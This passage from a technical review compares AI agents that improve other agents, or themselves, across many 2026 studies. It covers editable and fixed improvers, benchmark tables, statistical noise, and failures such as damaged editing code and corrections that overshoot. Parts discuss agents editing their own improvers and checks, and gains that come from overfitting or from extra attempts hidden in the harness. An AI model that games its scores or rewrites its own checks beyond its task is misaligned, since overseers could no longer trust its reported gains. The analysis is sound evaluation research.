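| Original, handwritten meta-skill | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
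| Improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

The comparison between the two meta-skills isolates the effect of evolving the improver. The difference of 4.8 points equals about four tasks out of 83. The pass rate rose in four domains, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest rise, 24 points in mathematics, is based on five tasks. Tao and colleagues attribute the gains to a stricter standard of evidence in the improved meta-skill. Under that standard, a fix counts as working only if a test run shows progress on the failure it was meant to address. This is plausible, but they did not test the standard separately.

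The main advantage of separation is that the improver can be reused. Improving the meta-skill used about as many tokens as optimising eleven task skills. Spread over 83 task skills, that adds about 13% to the tokens used for each, and the share falls each time the team reuses the meta-skill. A team that needs only two or three skills would probably do better to keep the handwritten meta-skill and use the tokens to optimise the task skills.

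The meta-score measures the gain on the same tasks that the agent used to improve the skill, so a meta-skill that encourages overfitting could score well. The SkillsBench results are a better guide because Tao and colleagues developed the task skills on one dataset and tested them on another.

### An improver that learns from its own edits

RSIFlow also has an improver that changes while remaining separate from the task agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the improver in round `t` as a pair:

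```
improver_t = (fixed model, harness_t)
```

In each of five rounds, the improver studies the task agent's runs and decides what is limiting its performance. It then chooses one of three kinds of change: training the task agent's model, rewriting its harness, or guiding the task agent as it revises its answers. It has two attempts, and the system accepts the first valid change that raises the score on that round's training tasks.

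Afterwards, the improver compares the task agent's runs before and after each change, including failed changes. It records what it learned in short entries that state when the advice applies, what to do, what to leave alone, and the evidence for and against. It can add, revise or merge entries, and it also updates the parts of its own harness that look them up. Its planning component does not change, so much of the improver's evolution consists of building a better-organised set of notes.

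With Qwen3-4B as the task agent's model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran the system with and without these updates to the improver:

| | Code | Tool use | Question answering with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| Improver fixed | 56.7 | 29.7 | 50.0 |
| Improver can change | 67.3 | 33.6 | 52.7 |

The changing improver did better in all three domains, and the difference was largest in code.

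They also gave successive versions of the improver the same starting agent, which is close to the swap test from the first section. The original improver and the latest one both rewrote the harness. On code, the agent scored 48.3 after the original improver's changes and 68.9 after the latest one's. On question answering, the scores were 44.6 and 54.1. Tool-use scores hardly differed, and the second version of the improver did slightly worse than the first on code.

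The latest version could have achieved this result by repeating earlier fixes, without being any better at finding new ones. It had already spent several rounds improving an agent that began from the same point, and its notes recorded which fixes had worked. A fairer test would use a different task agent or new domains, as the hyperagent transfer experiment did.

The paper also includes one of the few direct comparisons between a separated editable improver and hyperagents. With the smaller model, RSIFlow averaged 51.2 over six benchmarks and hyperagents averaged 41.3. However, RSIFlow could train the task agent's model, while hyperagents could change only code. SIA, which can also train the model but has a fixed improver, averaged 45.2. Training therefore probably explains part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improver and the task agent should share a program.

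Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested only small task models and say that the stability of the improver's updates needs more study. Their example run illustrates the concern. After the first accepted change, the average score was 32.2, below the starting agent's 37.5 in the ablation. If the two figures are comparable, an edit that helped on the training tasks had made the agent worse on the test tasks. Later rounds raised the average above the starting agent's.

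### Two populations that improve together

*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps one population of task agents and another of optimisers. A task agent is a program that tries to solve a mathematical problem. An optimiser is a program that prompts an LLM to rewrite other programs. Since an optimiser is also a program, one optimiser can rewrite another.

Optimisers are hard to rate by the gains they produce because the task agents keep getting better. An optimiser that worked on weak early agents may have produced a larger gain than a better optimiser that worked on strong later ones.

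In each round, Escher-Loop gives several optimisers the same task agents, and each optimiser produces a new one. When two optimisers are compared, the one whose agent scores higher wins, for example with 0.81 against 0.78. The wins and losses update each optimiser's Elo rating, a system used to rank chess players. The new task agents have to be tested anyway, so the ratings require no additional tests. One optimiser then writes a new optimiser from a sample of existing ones, and the new one joins the population.

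Liu and colleagues used three geometry problems. One is the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The table shows each method's best score, averaged over three runs, on two of the problems. Each method had the same token budget.

| Setup | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten optimiser | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| 50 fixed optimisers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
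| Optimisers change, but all keep the same rating | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Best evolved optimiser, then frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the kissing number problem, changing the optimisers helped greatly, but only when the system rated them by their results. When it rated them all equally, the score was barely above that of the single handwritten optimiser. On circle packing, the fixed pool of optimisers did as well as the full system.

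The fixed pool's score of 0.568 is well below that of one handwritten optimiser, so the 50 optimisers in the pool were probably a poor choice for this problem. Beating a weak fixed improver, such as this pool or the one-line improver in the hyperagent experiments, is little evidence of how a good fixed improver would do.

The frozen optimiser is more informative. It recovered about four-fifths of the full system's advantage over the handwritten optimiser on the kissing number problem, though it had already developed on that problem. On the third problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, it did worse than the handwritten optimiser.

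The evolved optimisers contain understandable strategies. Some detect when scores have stopped rising and prompt for more varied programs, and others use different prompts for exploring and for refining. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether such strategies transfer between problems.

### Putting a discovered agent in charge

Another way to change a separate improver is to replace it with one of the agents it has produced. Srikanth and colleagues did not do this during the main run of AIDE², but they tried it in a separate experiment they call the ignition test.

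Three new runs of 50 steps each used the best agent from the first 50 steps as the improver, and three other runs used the human-built improver. All six started by improving the same agent. The runs with the discovered improver ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with the human-built one at 0.782.

The discovered improver reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. The discovered improver may work faster, but the results varied too much to show this with only three runs of each. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say more runs would be too expensive. They do conclude that the discovered agent showed no obvious loss of ability as an improver. That is a respectable result for an agent that started as a much simpler program, but it is not evidence that improvement compounds.

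Separating the roles also lets a team run the ignition test before replacing the improver. Srikanth and colleagues argue that a discovered agent should take over only if it improves agents better than the current improver does. A hyperagent, by contrast, edits its own children whether or not anyone has tested how well it edits.

### Does a fixed improver cap progress?

The main objection to separation is that a fixed improver limits progress and needs new handwritten parts for each domain, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did for paper review. But an improver can change while remaining separate.

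Zhou gives a reason for separating the improver from the agent it improves. When the same code both performs the task and decides how to rewrite itself, it is hard to tell what is being improved from the method of improving it.

Three of the separated systems report a starting score along with results for a fixed and a changing improver:

| System | Measure | Start | Improver fixed | Improver can change |
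|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIFlow | average over three domains | 37.5 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| Zhou's three layers | average over five games | 18.9 | 33.1 | 41.4 |
| Skill∞ | SkillsBench pass rate | 45.5 | 55.9 | 60.7 |

In each case, the fixed improver produced 58% to 68% of the total gain. The share was similar in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a fixed improver produced 63% of the gain on SWE-bench. The systems and tasks are too different for the exact shares to mean much. But the results suggest that an editable improver is a useful addition to a fixed one, and that it can bring a similar benefit whether or not the improver and the agent are a single program.

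Results on individual tasks vary a lot around the averages. In Zhou's experiments, allowing the improver to change raised scores by 19 points on TextWorld, a set of text adventures, but by only 4 on BabyAI, where agents follow simple instructions in a grid. It made almost no difference on puzzle tasks held back for testing, with scores of 0.98 against 1.00 on one group, 1.00 against 0.96 on another, and 0.36 against 0.34 on the third.

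None of these experiments shows a fixed improver reaching a permanent limit. RSIFlow and Zhou's system ran for only five rounds, so a fixed improver may have been slower without being stuck. AIDE²'s fixed improver was still finding better agents at step 85 of a 100-step run.

Skill∞ best addresses transfer between domains. It used one improved meta-skill for all eight SkillsBench domains, and the task skills started from a template with no advice about the task. The same method produced GPU code that ran 1.62 times as fast as the reference on average, compared with 1.18 times for SkillEvolver. However, a person wrote the original meta-skill, and results fell in three domains, which shows that general advice can be worse than what it replaces.

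A fixed improver can also need less handwritten material than the objection implies. ACE follows a set procedure in which one model call reflects on each attempt and another adds lessons to the solver's prompt. JAZ's improver had general instructions and could decide when to read a record, how many tasks to send at once, and whether to change a prompt or a tool. ACE's improver cost about ten times as much per task as JAZ's, so Li, Liu and colleagues let it learn from only the first 42 tasks. As models get better, a short description of the job may be enough where an older system needed a detailed procedure.

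Like hyperagents, each separated system keeps some handwritten parts. RSIFlow's designers chose the three kinds of change and the rule for accepting them, and Escher-Loop's designers chose the rating system.

### What separation costs

A team that keeps the two programs separate has to maintain both, and an improvement in one doesn't automatically reach the other. In AIDE², the research agent developed short summaries to replace long histories. These would also be useful to an improver that has to read about dozens of earlier agents, but the improver in the main run could not adopt them. Passing them on required installing a discovered agent as the improver, and even a basic test of that took six more runs.

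The two programs also need an interface through which the improver can see what the task agent did and the task agent can accept what the improver writes. Zhou's system requires every new harness to keep the same connection to the tasks but lets the improver redesign almost anything else.

JAZ illustrates the problems a poor interface can cause. In the full version, a solver's history is a variable that it can return whole to the improver. Without this feature, the improver had to ask each solver to write out its history. The solvers left things out and used more tokens, and their cost per run was $14.30 instead of $10.90. A merged program would not necessarily avoid the problem, since hyperagents also learn about earlier runs by reading saved files.

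In RSIFlow, a lesson one agent learns can stay with that agent, even though the task agent and the improver store lessons in similar ways. The task agent has skills for doing tasks, and the improver has separate skills for diagnosing and changing agents. If the task agent learns to check that a tool call succeeded, the improver won't start checking its own tool calls unless someone copies the lesson across or the improver learns it separately.

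Separation is a bigger drawback when the improver and the task agent do similar jobs. If the task is coding, each could use some of what the other learns, but separate programs can't do this unless they share a library of tools. Most of what a task agent learns from judging papers or controlling a robot would not help the improver, so separating them loses very little.

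## What happens when the improver is held fixed?

The hyperagent experiments compared an editable improver with a frozen one-line prompt, which was easy to beat. Two later studies froze stronger improvers. In both, the editable improver did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) hypothesizes that a system with a fixed improver stalls once its remaining failures need a style of diagnosis that the improver cannot learn, which is a plausible reason to expect a larger gap. If that is right, such a system should keep up at first and then fall behind.

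### Learning from records of past edits

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) describes a coding agent that solves tasks and also edits its own code. Unlike the self-editing agents described so far, it uses no task scores during the search and learns only from records of earlier edits. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the code it changed.

The search develops two lineages side by side, each a chain of versions with its own instruction:

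- In the capability lineage, the agent looks for something it does badly and builds a reusable tool or procedure for it.
- In the adaptive lineage, the agent tries to get better at changing its approach when an action fails or the evidence contradicts its plan.

The starting agent edits itself once under each instruction to produce the first records. The researchers keep these records but discard the edited code, so both lineages begin with the same agent. In each generation, the current agent of each lineage reads both lineages' latest records and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the next agent. After ten generations, the researchers test the last agent in each lineage, without choosing the best version along the way.

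Useful tools spread between the lineages because both have access to both records. In generation 6 of the GPT run, one lineage wrote a text-search tool and the other wrote a tool for reading long records. Each copied the other's tool in generation 7. In generation 8, both lineages limited the total length of the output, because several short excerpts could still add up to an oversized reply.

The final GPT agents did not use the record reader on any of 269 benchmark tasks. It was purely a tool for self-improvement, so the improver changed in ways unrelated to solving tasks. The fixed-improver version helps to show whether such changes led to better edits.

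When the improver is held fixed, the starting agent makes every edit. It reads the same kind of records and works on the newest code in each lineage. Another variant keeps the improver editable but removes the records. The table shows the share of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the final agents solved. In each family, a larger model made the edits and a smaller one solved the tasks.

| Setup | GPT-5.6: capability, adaptive | GPT-5.6 mean | DeepSeek V4: capability, adaptive | DeepSeek V4 mean |
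|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Editable improver, no records | 75.0, 73.3 | 74.2 | 82.5, 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Fixed improver, with records | 73.3, 75.8 | 74.6 | 82.5, 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Full SelfSearch | 77.5, 75.0 | 76.2 | 86.7, 86.7 | 86.7 |

The editable improver averaged higher than the fixed one with both model families, by 1.7 points with GPT-5.6 (before rounding) and 2.9 points with DeepSeek V4. Removing the editable improver's records lowered the average about as much as freezing the improver did. If these differences are real, an editable improver must have a record of what earlier edits did in order to outperform a fixed improver that has one.

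### How much of the difference is noise?

A difference of 2.9 points on 120 tasks is three and a half tasks per agent. Across both lineages, the DeepSeek agents succeeded in 208 of 240 attempts with the editable improver and 201 with the fixed one. The GPT agents succeeded in 183 with the editable improver and 179 with the fixed one.

For a success rate `p` measured on `n` tasks, the standard error is:

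```
standard error = sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n)
               = sqrt(0.85 * 0.15 / 120)
               = 0.033
```

A single score near 85% therefore has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the effect. Averaging two lineages makes each mean more precise, but the difference between two means includes the error of both. If all the attempts were independent, the 2.9-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. Combining the two model families gives a difference of 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.6.

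The attempts are not independent, since every agent faced the same 120 tasks. That makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the calculation suggests, because neither setup can get an easier set of tasks. However, the calculation also leaves out variation between searches, which may be a larger source of noise. Each setup went through its ten generations only once per model family, and a second search could produce quite different agents. Yang and colleagues say further work should examine how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

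An experiment with independent attempts would need about 2,200 tasks for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at this level. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Comparing results task by task or running each task several times would reduce the number needed.

SWE-bench Verified has problems of its own. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

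These flaws affect both versions of SelfSearch, so they don't obviously favour either. But at 85%, only 18 of the 120 tasks remain unsolved. If some of those have faulty tests, a better improver could produce gains on very few tasks.

Yang and colleagues ran the fixed-improver version only on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, would have been a better test, because full SelfSearch raised the average score there by 6.2 points with GPT-5.6 and 7.3 with DeepSeek V4.

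In full SelfSearch, each agent edits a copy of itself, so it works with the tools it is changing. In the frozen version, the starting agent edits a program that becomes less and less like its own. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of an editable improver with the effect of using the same agent as both improver and target.

### An improver that could change but didn't

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measure how far an agent's gains spread beyond the tasks it practised on. They use six games. Farm and Combat mainly require planning, Hero and Sweepmine require reasoning, and MC (a browser version of Minecraft) and Astray (a maze) require exploration. An agent practises on one game and may revise itself after each task. The benchmark then has five levels:

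- **G0:** a practice task that the agent meets again later
- **G1:** new tasks from the same game at the same difficulty
- **G2:** harder tasks from the same game
- **G3:** a different game that requires the same main ability
- **G4:** a game that requires a different ability

For an agent that practised on Combat, a card game with a series of fights, G2 means stronger enemies and more fights, G3 means running a farm, and G4 might mean finding mines on a grid.

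The study compares HyperAgents, which may edit everything, with ACE and AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering). ACE adds lessons to an agent's prompt. In AHE, an improver studies the agent's runs and then rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and code.

At G1, 16 of the 18 combinations of method and game improved. HyperAgents had the highest final score on Farm, Combat and Astray, and AHE had the highest on Sweepmine, Hero and MC. Rankings also depended on the level. On Farm, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE at the practice difficulty (1.179 against 1.080) but lower on harder tasks (0.942 against 1.069).

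The main experiment's close results came from three methods whose improvers all stayed the same in practice, even though HyperAgents could edit its own. Xu and colleagues had a model sort all the changes that were still in place at the end. HyperAgents had kept 345 changes across the six games, all of them to the task agent's prompts, memory or code and none to the improver.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that HyperAgents has little tendency to modify its improver spontaneously. The benchmark's procedure may also have discouraged such changes. When a method proposes a new version, the benchmark runs that version on the task the agent has just attempted, so a better improver does not immediately improve the result. The benchmark also provides detailed feedback after each practice task, whereas the original hyperagents had to write their own tools for finding and summarising results.

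In a follow-up experiment, Xu and colleagues explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. They applied the hyperagent method to DeepSeek Harness, an existing agent harness, and called the result HyperDSH. They tested it on new Combat tasks at the practice difficulty. Scores are relative to the best plan a limited search found, so they can exceed 1.

| Setup | Combat score | Share of kept changes that altered the improver |
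|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, unmodified | 0.751 | none |
| HyperDSH with DeepSeek, fixed improver | 1.207 | 0% |
| HyperDSH with DeepSeek, editable improver | 1.326 | 40.5% |
| HyperDSH with GPT-5.6 Sol, editable improver | 1.274 | 20.5% |
| HyperDSH with Claude Opus 5.5, editable improver | 0.941 | 45.2% |
| HyperAgents from the main experiment | 1.433 | 0% |

With DeepSeek, the editable improver scored 1.326 and the fixed one 1.207. The fixed improver achieved 79% of the editable one's gain over the unmodified harness, a somewhat larger share than in the separated systems. Each setup has only one score on a single game, with no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary.

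The other rows suggest that scores vary a lot. The setup that changed its improver most had the lowest score of any improved agent, and the agent with the highest score kept no improver changes. These setups used different models or starting harnesses, so they are not a fair test of editability, but they do show that 0.119 is a small difference for this game.

The choice of practice tasks mattered far more. HyperAgents scored 1.433 after practising on varied Combat tasks and only 0.772 after practising on one fixed task. This may be partly because one idea helps so much in Combat. Both AHE and HyperAgents wrote a program that compares possible plays and looks for the one that leaves the player healthiest. A run that finds this idea will do well whether or not its improver changes.

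Results were less encouraging on the practice tasks, where agents scored lower on a repeated task than on their first attempt in 8 of the 18 combinations. ACE had four of these losses, and AHE and HyperAgents had two each. Several were tiny, such as a fall from 0.274 to 0.265, but AHE dropped from 0.903 to 0.728 on MC. HyperAgents kept no changes to its improver, so it is unlikely that any of these losses came from an improver damaging itself.

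### Four methods with the same model

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares HyperAgents with AHE, A-Evolve and GEPA, three methods with fixed improvers. A-Evolve turns feedback from an agent's runs into lasting changes to the agent. GEPA has a model reflect on the runs and rewrite the agent's prompts, and it keeps versions that do well on different tasks.

All four methods used GPT-5.4 and ran for 20 generations. The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2 and 97 banking tasks, in which an agent uses tools to serve a customer. Each method ran on two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. A method could rewrite MiniSWE's source code but could change only the outer parts of Codex, such as prompts, skills and configuration. Every starting and final agent attempted each task eight times, which makes these scores much steadier than scores from single attempts.

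The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points. The last row describes a fifth method that the researchers built afterwards.

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal-Bench, MiniSWE | Terminal-Bench, Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 | +4.5 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 | +4.1 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
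| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| AGE | +6.6 | +7.9 | +5.9 | +3.5 | +6.0 |

HyperAgents clearly beat two of the fixed improvers and roughly matched AHE, but these results include tasks that the methods used during the search. On tasks not used in the search, AHE gained about 5 points on average and HyperAgents about 2, though this comparison covers only 27 banking tasks and 20 terminal tasks. HyperAgents' searches cost 7% to 30% less than AHE's.

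The fixed improvers differ from one another more than the best of them differs from HyperAgents, so a comparison between "fixed" and "editable" improvers depends heavily on which fixed improver the researchers pick. The comparison also involves many other differences, including how AHE and HyperAgents read runs, choose parents and accept edits.

Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE) gives a better idea of how much the improver matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied the finished runs and, with help from an agent, revised four steps of A-Evolve: how it chooses a parent, analyses runs, makes edits and decides what to accept. The model and the evaluation stayed the same. In all four settings, the revised version beat the original by 4 to 10 points and also beat HyperAgents.

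AGE's improver is fixed during a run. It changed only once, between runs, and people decided what to install. The result supports the idea that a better improver is worth having, but not that the system must be able to rewrite its improver while it runs. AGE had an advantage because its designers had already studied runs on the same two benchmarks, so a test on new benchmarks would be fairer.

*FreeEvolve* reports a comparable outcome for an improver that learns from experience. An agent runs its own improvement campaign, and a second process uses the results to teach it how to run the next one. In four environments, the learned improver matched or exceeded hand-designed ones. It carried forward a way of organising the campaign, but little domain-specific knowledge.

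Wang, Wang and colleagues also held the improver fixed to find out which agents have the most room to improve. They had the A-Evolve improver produce three new versions of each final agent from the four methods. They then checked whether the methods' usual rules for choosing a parent would have picked the agent that gained most.

On Terminal-Bench, the rules picked the right agent 56% to 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four. On the banking tasks, they picked it only 9% to 18% of the time. With only four groups of agents, the exact figures mean little, but the contrast is another reason to be wary of choosing parents by task score outside coding.

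### Would more attempts do as well?

An improvement run uses a lot of computation, which a team could instead use to give the original agent more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies had not compared these two options at equal budgets. They did so on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

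Each method had a budget of five attempts per task:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five separate attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** shows the agent its previous attempt and asks for a better one.
- **Harness evolution** tries all the tasks once, revises the shared harness, and repeats. The researchers used AHE for this, without the part that looks up existing harnesses elsewhere.
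- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task between attempts.

In one version of the experiment, the agents had no access to the tests that determine success. In the other, they could use the results of those tests both to improve and to pick an answer. The table gives the average success rate across the three models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
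| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Harness evolution did worse than both simple methods in both versions. Without test results, it did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged.

The right-hand column puts harness evolution at a disadvantage. It counts a task as solved by parallel sampling if any of five attempts passes the tests, but gives the average success rate of a single attempt for harness evolution. If one success in five counts for both, harness evolution scores 79.0, which is still behind but much closer. Real jobs also seldom come with the tests that will be used to judge them. And a team has to run the extra attempts every time it uses the agent, whereas it can reuse a better harness without searching again.

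That last advantage matters only if the harness works on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, using another 10 to choose among them, and running the winner on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after evolution.

That is a poor result for AHE, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points, and five rounds is a short run. In the four-method comparison, which allowed 20 generations, AHE improved on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks with both harnesses. Both experiments provide little evidence about editable improvers because AHE's improver is fixed. A longer search with an editable improver might use its budget better, but nobody has compared hyperagents with extra attempts in this way.

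Changes to the harness helped far more in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Across the 25 public games, harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compares successive frames of a game. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, where a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable tasks. The agents adapted the harness to each game separately, so these gains may not carry over to other games.

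The harness itself can also come to include extra attempts. A harness that tries a task three times and submits the best answer will score higher on new tasks too, so a test on held-out tasks doesn't show where the gain came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents worked this way. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives a procedure for dividing a gain into overfitting, extra computation per task, and a remainder, which is an upper bound on general improvement. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain.

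This objection largely doesn't apply to SelfSearch's results on SWE-bench Verified, because its final agents cost less per task than the starting agent. With DeepSeek V4, the average cost per task fell from 2.1 cents to 1.7 cents in one lineage and 1.8 cents in the other.

### What the comparisons leave untested

The table lists each difference with the amount of evidence behind it. A positive difference favours the editable improver in the first four rows and harness evolution in the last two.

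| Comparison | Difference | Sample | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek V4, editable or fixed improver | +2.9 points | 120 tasks, two agents per setup, one search | freezing also separates the editor from the agent it edits; flawed benchmark |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, editable or fixed improver | +1.7 points | the same | the same, and the two lineages disagree |
| HyperDSH with DeepSeek, editable or fixed improver | +0.119 (1.326 against 1.207) | one game, one score per setup | scores on this game vary widely between setups |
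| HyperAgents or AHE | −0.4 points on average | 186 tasks, eight attempts each, two harnesses | the methods differ in many other ways |
| Harness evolution or parallel sampling, without test results | −4.9 points | 89 tasks, three models, two runs | only AHE, only five rounds |
| Evolved or original harness on new tasks | 0.0 points | 34 tasks, three models | the same, and a small test set |

All three experiments that froze an improver got better results with an editable one, which is weak evidence for a small benefit. They also compared only the agents at the end of a run. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, counts a gain as recursive only when an updated improver passes what amounts to a swap test against its predecessor. It finds that few systems update the improver at all, and even fewer show such a gain.

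No published experiment appears to compare a one-program design with a two-program design while keeping the improver equally editable in both. SelfSearch comes close, but its fixed-improver version changes both the number of programs and whether the improver can be edited.

Such a test also needs a careful definition of "one program". Yang and colleagues count SelfSearch and SICA as unified because the same agent solves tasks and edits itself, but they do not count hyperagents, which have a separate task agent and improver inside one editable program. Comparing SelfSearch with a hyperagent, using the same models, records and budget, would show whether one agent should do both jobs, but not whether the two roles should share a program, because they do in both systems.

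## What makes self-modifying agents regress or stall?

Self-modifying agents often get worse for a while, or stop improving, even when no version has gamed its score. An edit can damage the code that makes later edits, a correction can overshoot, the system can keep building on the wrong version, and new lessons can displace old ones. Separating the improver from the task agent prevents damage to the editing code if the improver itself is never modified, but it does much less to prevent the other failures.

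### Damage to the code that makes the edits

An improver needs working code to read files, call the model and save changes. If a run can edit that code, one bad edit can spoil every later edit. STOP had this problem when weaker models made its only improver worse.

Partial damage is the hardest to notice. A paper-reviewing agent with a faulty file tool can still start and judge papers as well as before, but many of the modified versions it creates won't run.

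The usual first defence is a compile check, which tests whether a new version runs. Hyperagents must pass one to enter the archive. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) also requires new versions of its coding agents on SWE-bench to solve at least one of ten programming tasks. This requirement could expose a faulty file tool that a compile check would miss.

The rule for choosing parents can lead to more failed attempts when a version has hidden damage. Zhang and colleagues divide a hyperagent's weight by one plus the number of its working children, which spreads the search out. A version whose children all fail to run keeps a count of zero, so these failures never lower its weight. If it has the same task score as a healthy version with four working children, it is five times as likely to become the next parent. Counting every attempted child would fix this.

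Another defence is rollback, which restores an earlier version after a bad edit. It works only if the code that performs it still runs after the edit. In Gödel Agent, the agent that has just changed itself decides whether to roll back, so it can't undo an edit that stops it from running.

An archive is safer because the outer loop stores earlier versions where the agent can't damage them. A broken version then wastes only the rounds the system spends on it. Without an archive, the hyperagents' median score on paper review stayed at zero.

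Even an archive doesn't help if the system keeps returning to the same faulty version. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) reports a run of SICA on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 800 tests. After 360 tests, SICA got stuck in a loop of errors because its prompts had grown too long for the model. SICA always uses the best version so far to make the next edit, which may explain the loop. If that version can't finish an edit, it produces nothing better, so SICA selects it again.

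A fixed improver in its own program is safe from this damage, but an editable one is not, even if it is separate from the task agent. An editable improver therefore needs the same checks and archive. Merging the improver with the task agent adds another risk, because an edit meant to help with the tasks can break code that the improver also uses.

### Sharing repairs between branches

An archive protects good versions by keeping branches apart, but this also stops a repair or useful tool in one branch from reaching the others. Weng and colleagues' system, GEA, lets branches share what they have learned. In each round, it picks two parents, favouring agents that score well and whose solved tasks differ from those of similar agents. It pools their past code changes, their attempts at failed tasks, and the logs and results of those attempts. Each parent then edits its own code with access to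 the whole pool.

To test robustness, Weng and colleagues put bugs into an agent's code by hand and paired the agent with a healthy one. The damaged agent took an average of 1.4 rounds to fix the bug when paired, compared with 5.0 when it worked alone, as it would in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). There were only five trials of each kind, but every paired trial took one or two rounds and every trial alone took at least four.

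A working example speeds up repair, but the result is weaker evidence of how damage affects a whole run. A system with an archive can return to an earlier working version instead of repairing a broken one. The bugs also must have left the damaged agents some ability to edit, since they eventually fixed them.

Sharing may matter more for spreading improvements. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove progress on SWE-bench Verified. The best GEA agent had eight of them, while the best agent from a DGM-style baseline had five. The missing four had appeared in other branches of the baseline but never reached its best agent.

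GEA scored 71.0% and the baseline scored 56.7% after producing the same number of agents. The two systems also choose parents differently, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

### Corrections that overshoot

An improver can be in perfect working order and still push an agent too far. During one hyperagent run, the system's own notes recorded these results for paper review:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of papers it accepted | Accuracy on accepted papers | Accuracy on rejected papers |
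|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

The last two columns group papers by the conference's decision. Version 55 was harsh and version 64 was more balanced, but version 66 accepted almost everything. According to the notes, this was caused by changes made in version 65, including phrases such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work". The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection, a target acceptance rate of about 40%, and an instruction to reject borderline papers unless their contribution was clearly valuable.

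An improver can easily overshoot because one phrase in the instructions affects the judgment of every paper. If many papers are borderline, a small change in tone can reverse a large share of the decisions. The improver has no obvious way to make an instruction to be fair half as strong, whereas a numerical optimiser can take smaller steps as it nears its target.

Accuracy is also a poor warning signal. Versions 55 and 64 differ by only 2 points in accuracy, although one accepted twice as many papers as the other. With 100 papers, the standard error in accuracy is about 5 points, so even the fall to 52% could be partly chance, but the jump in acceptance from 53% to 94% is too large to be explained that way.

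The bias check that a hyperagent wrote for itself used this second kind of evidence to detect the version that accepted 99% of papers. But the check is meant for extreme cases, and one with a high threshold would miss version 55, which rejected three-quarters of the papers.

The notes can also contain mistakes. One entry lists 53% as version 64's acceptance rate, and another lists it as the rejection rate. The conferences had accepted about half the papers, so the acceptance rate should be roughly the average of the last two columns, (64 + 42) / 2, or 53%. The mix-up matters little here because the true rejection rate was close, at 47%, but a written memory can pass such errors on to later versions.

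The edits that led to the improved mathematics grader contain a similar reversal. One included an instruction to give no credit for proving 80% of a milestone, and the next included an instruction to be "MORE LENIENT" with partial credit. The run still produced a grader that beat the human-designed one, so overshooting does not necessarily prevent progress if the system keeps its better versions.

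Overshooting doesn't depend on shared code, since a separate improver given the same results could write the same phrases. An editable improver has a small advantage because it can add a bias check that its designers didn't think of. If the designers do think of it, they can add the check to a fixed improver in a few lines of code.

### Building on the wrong version

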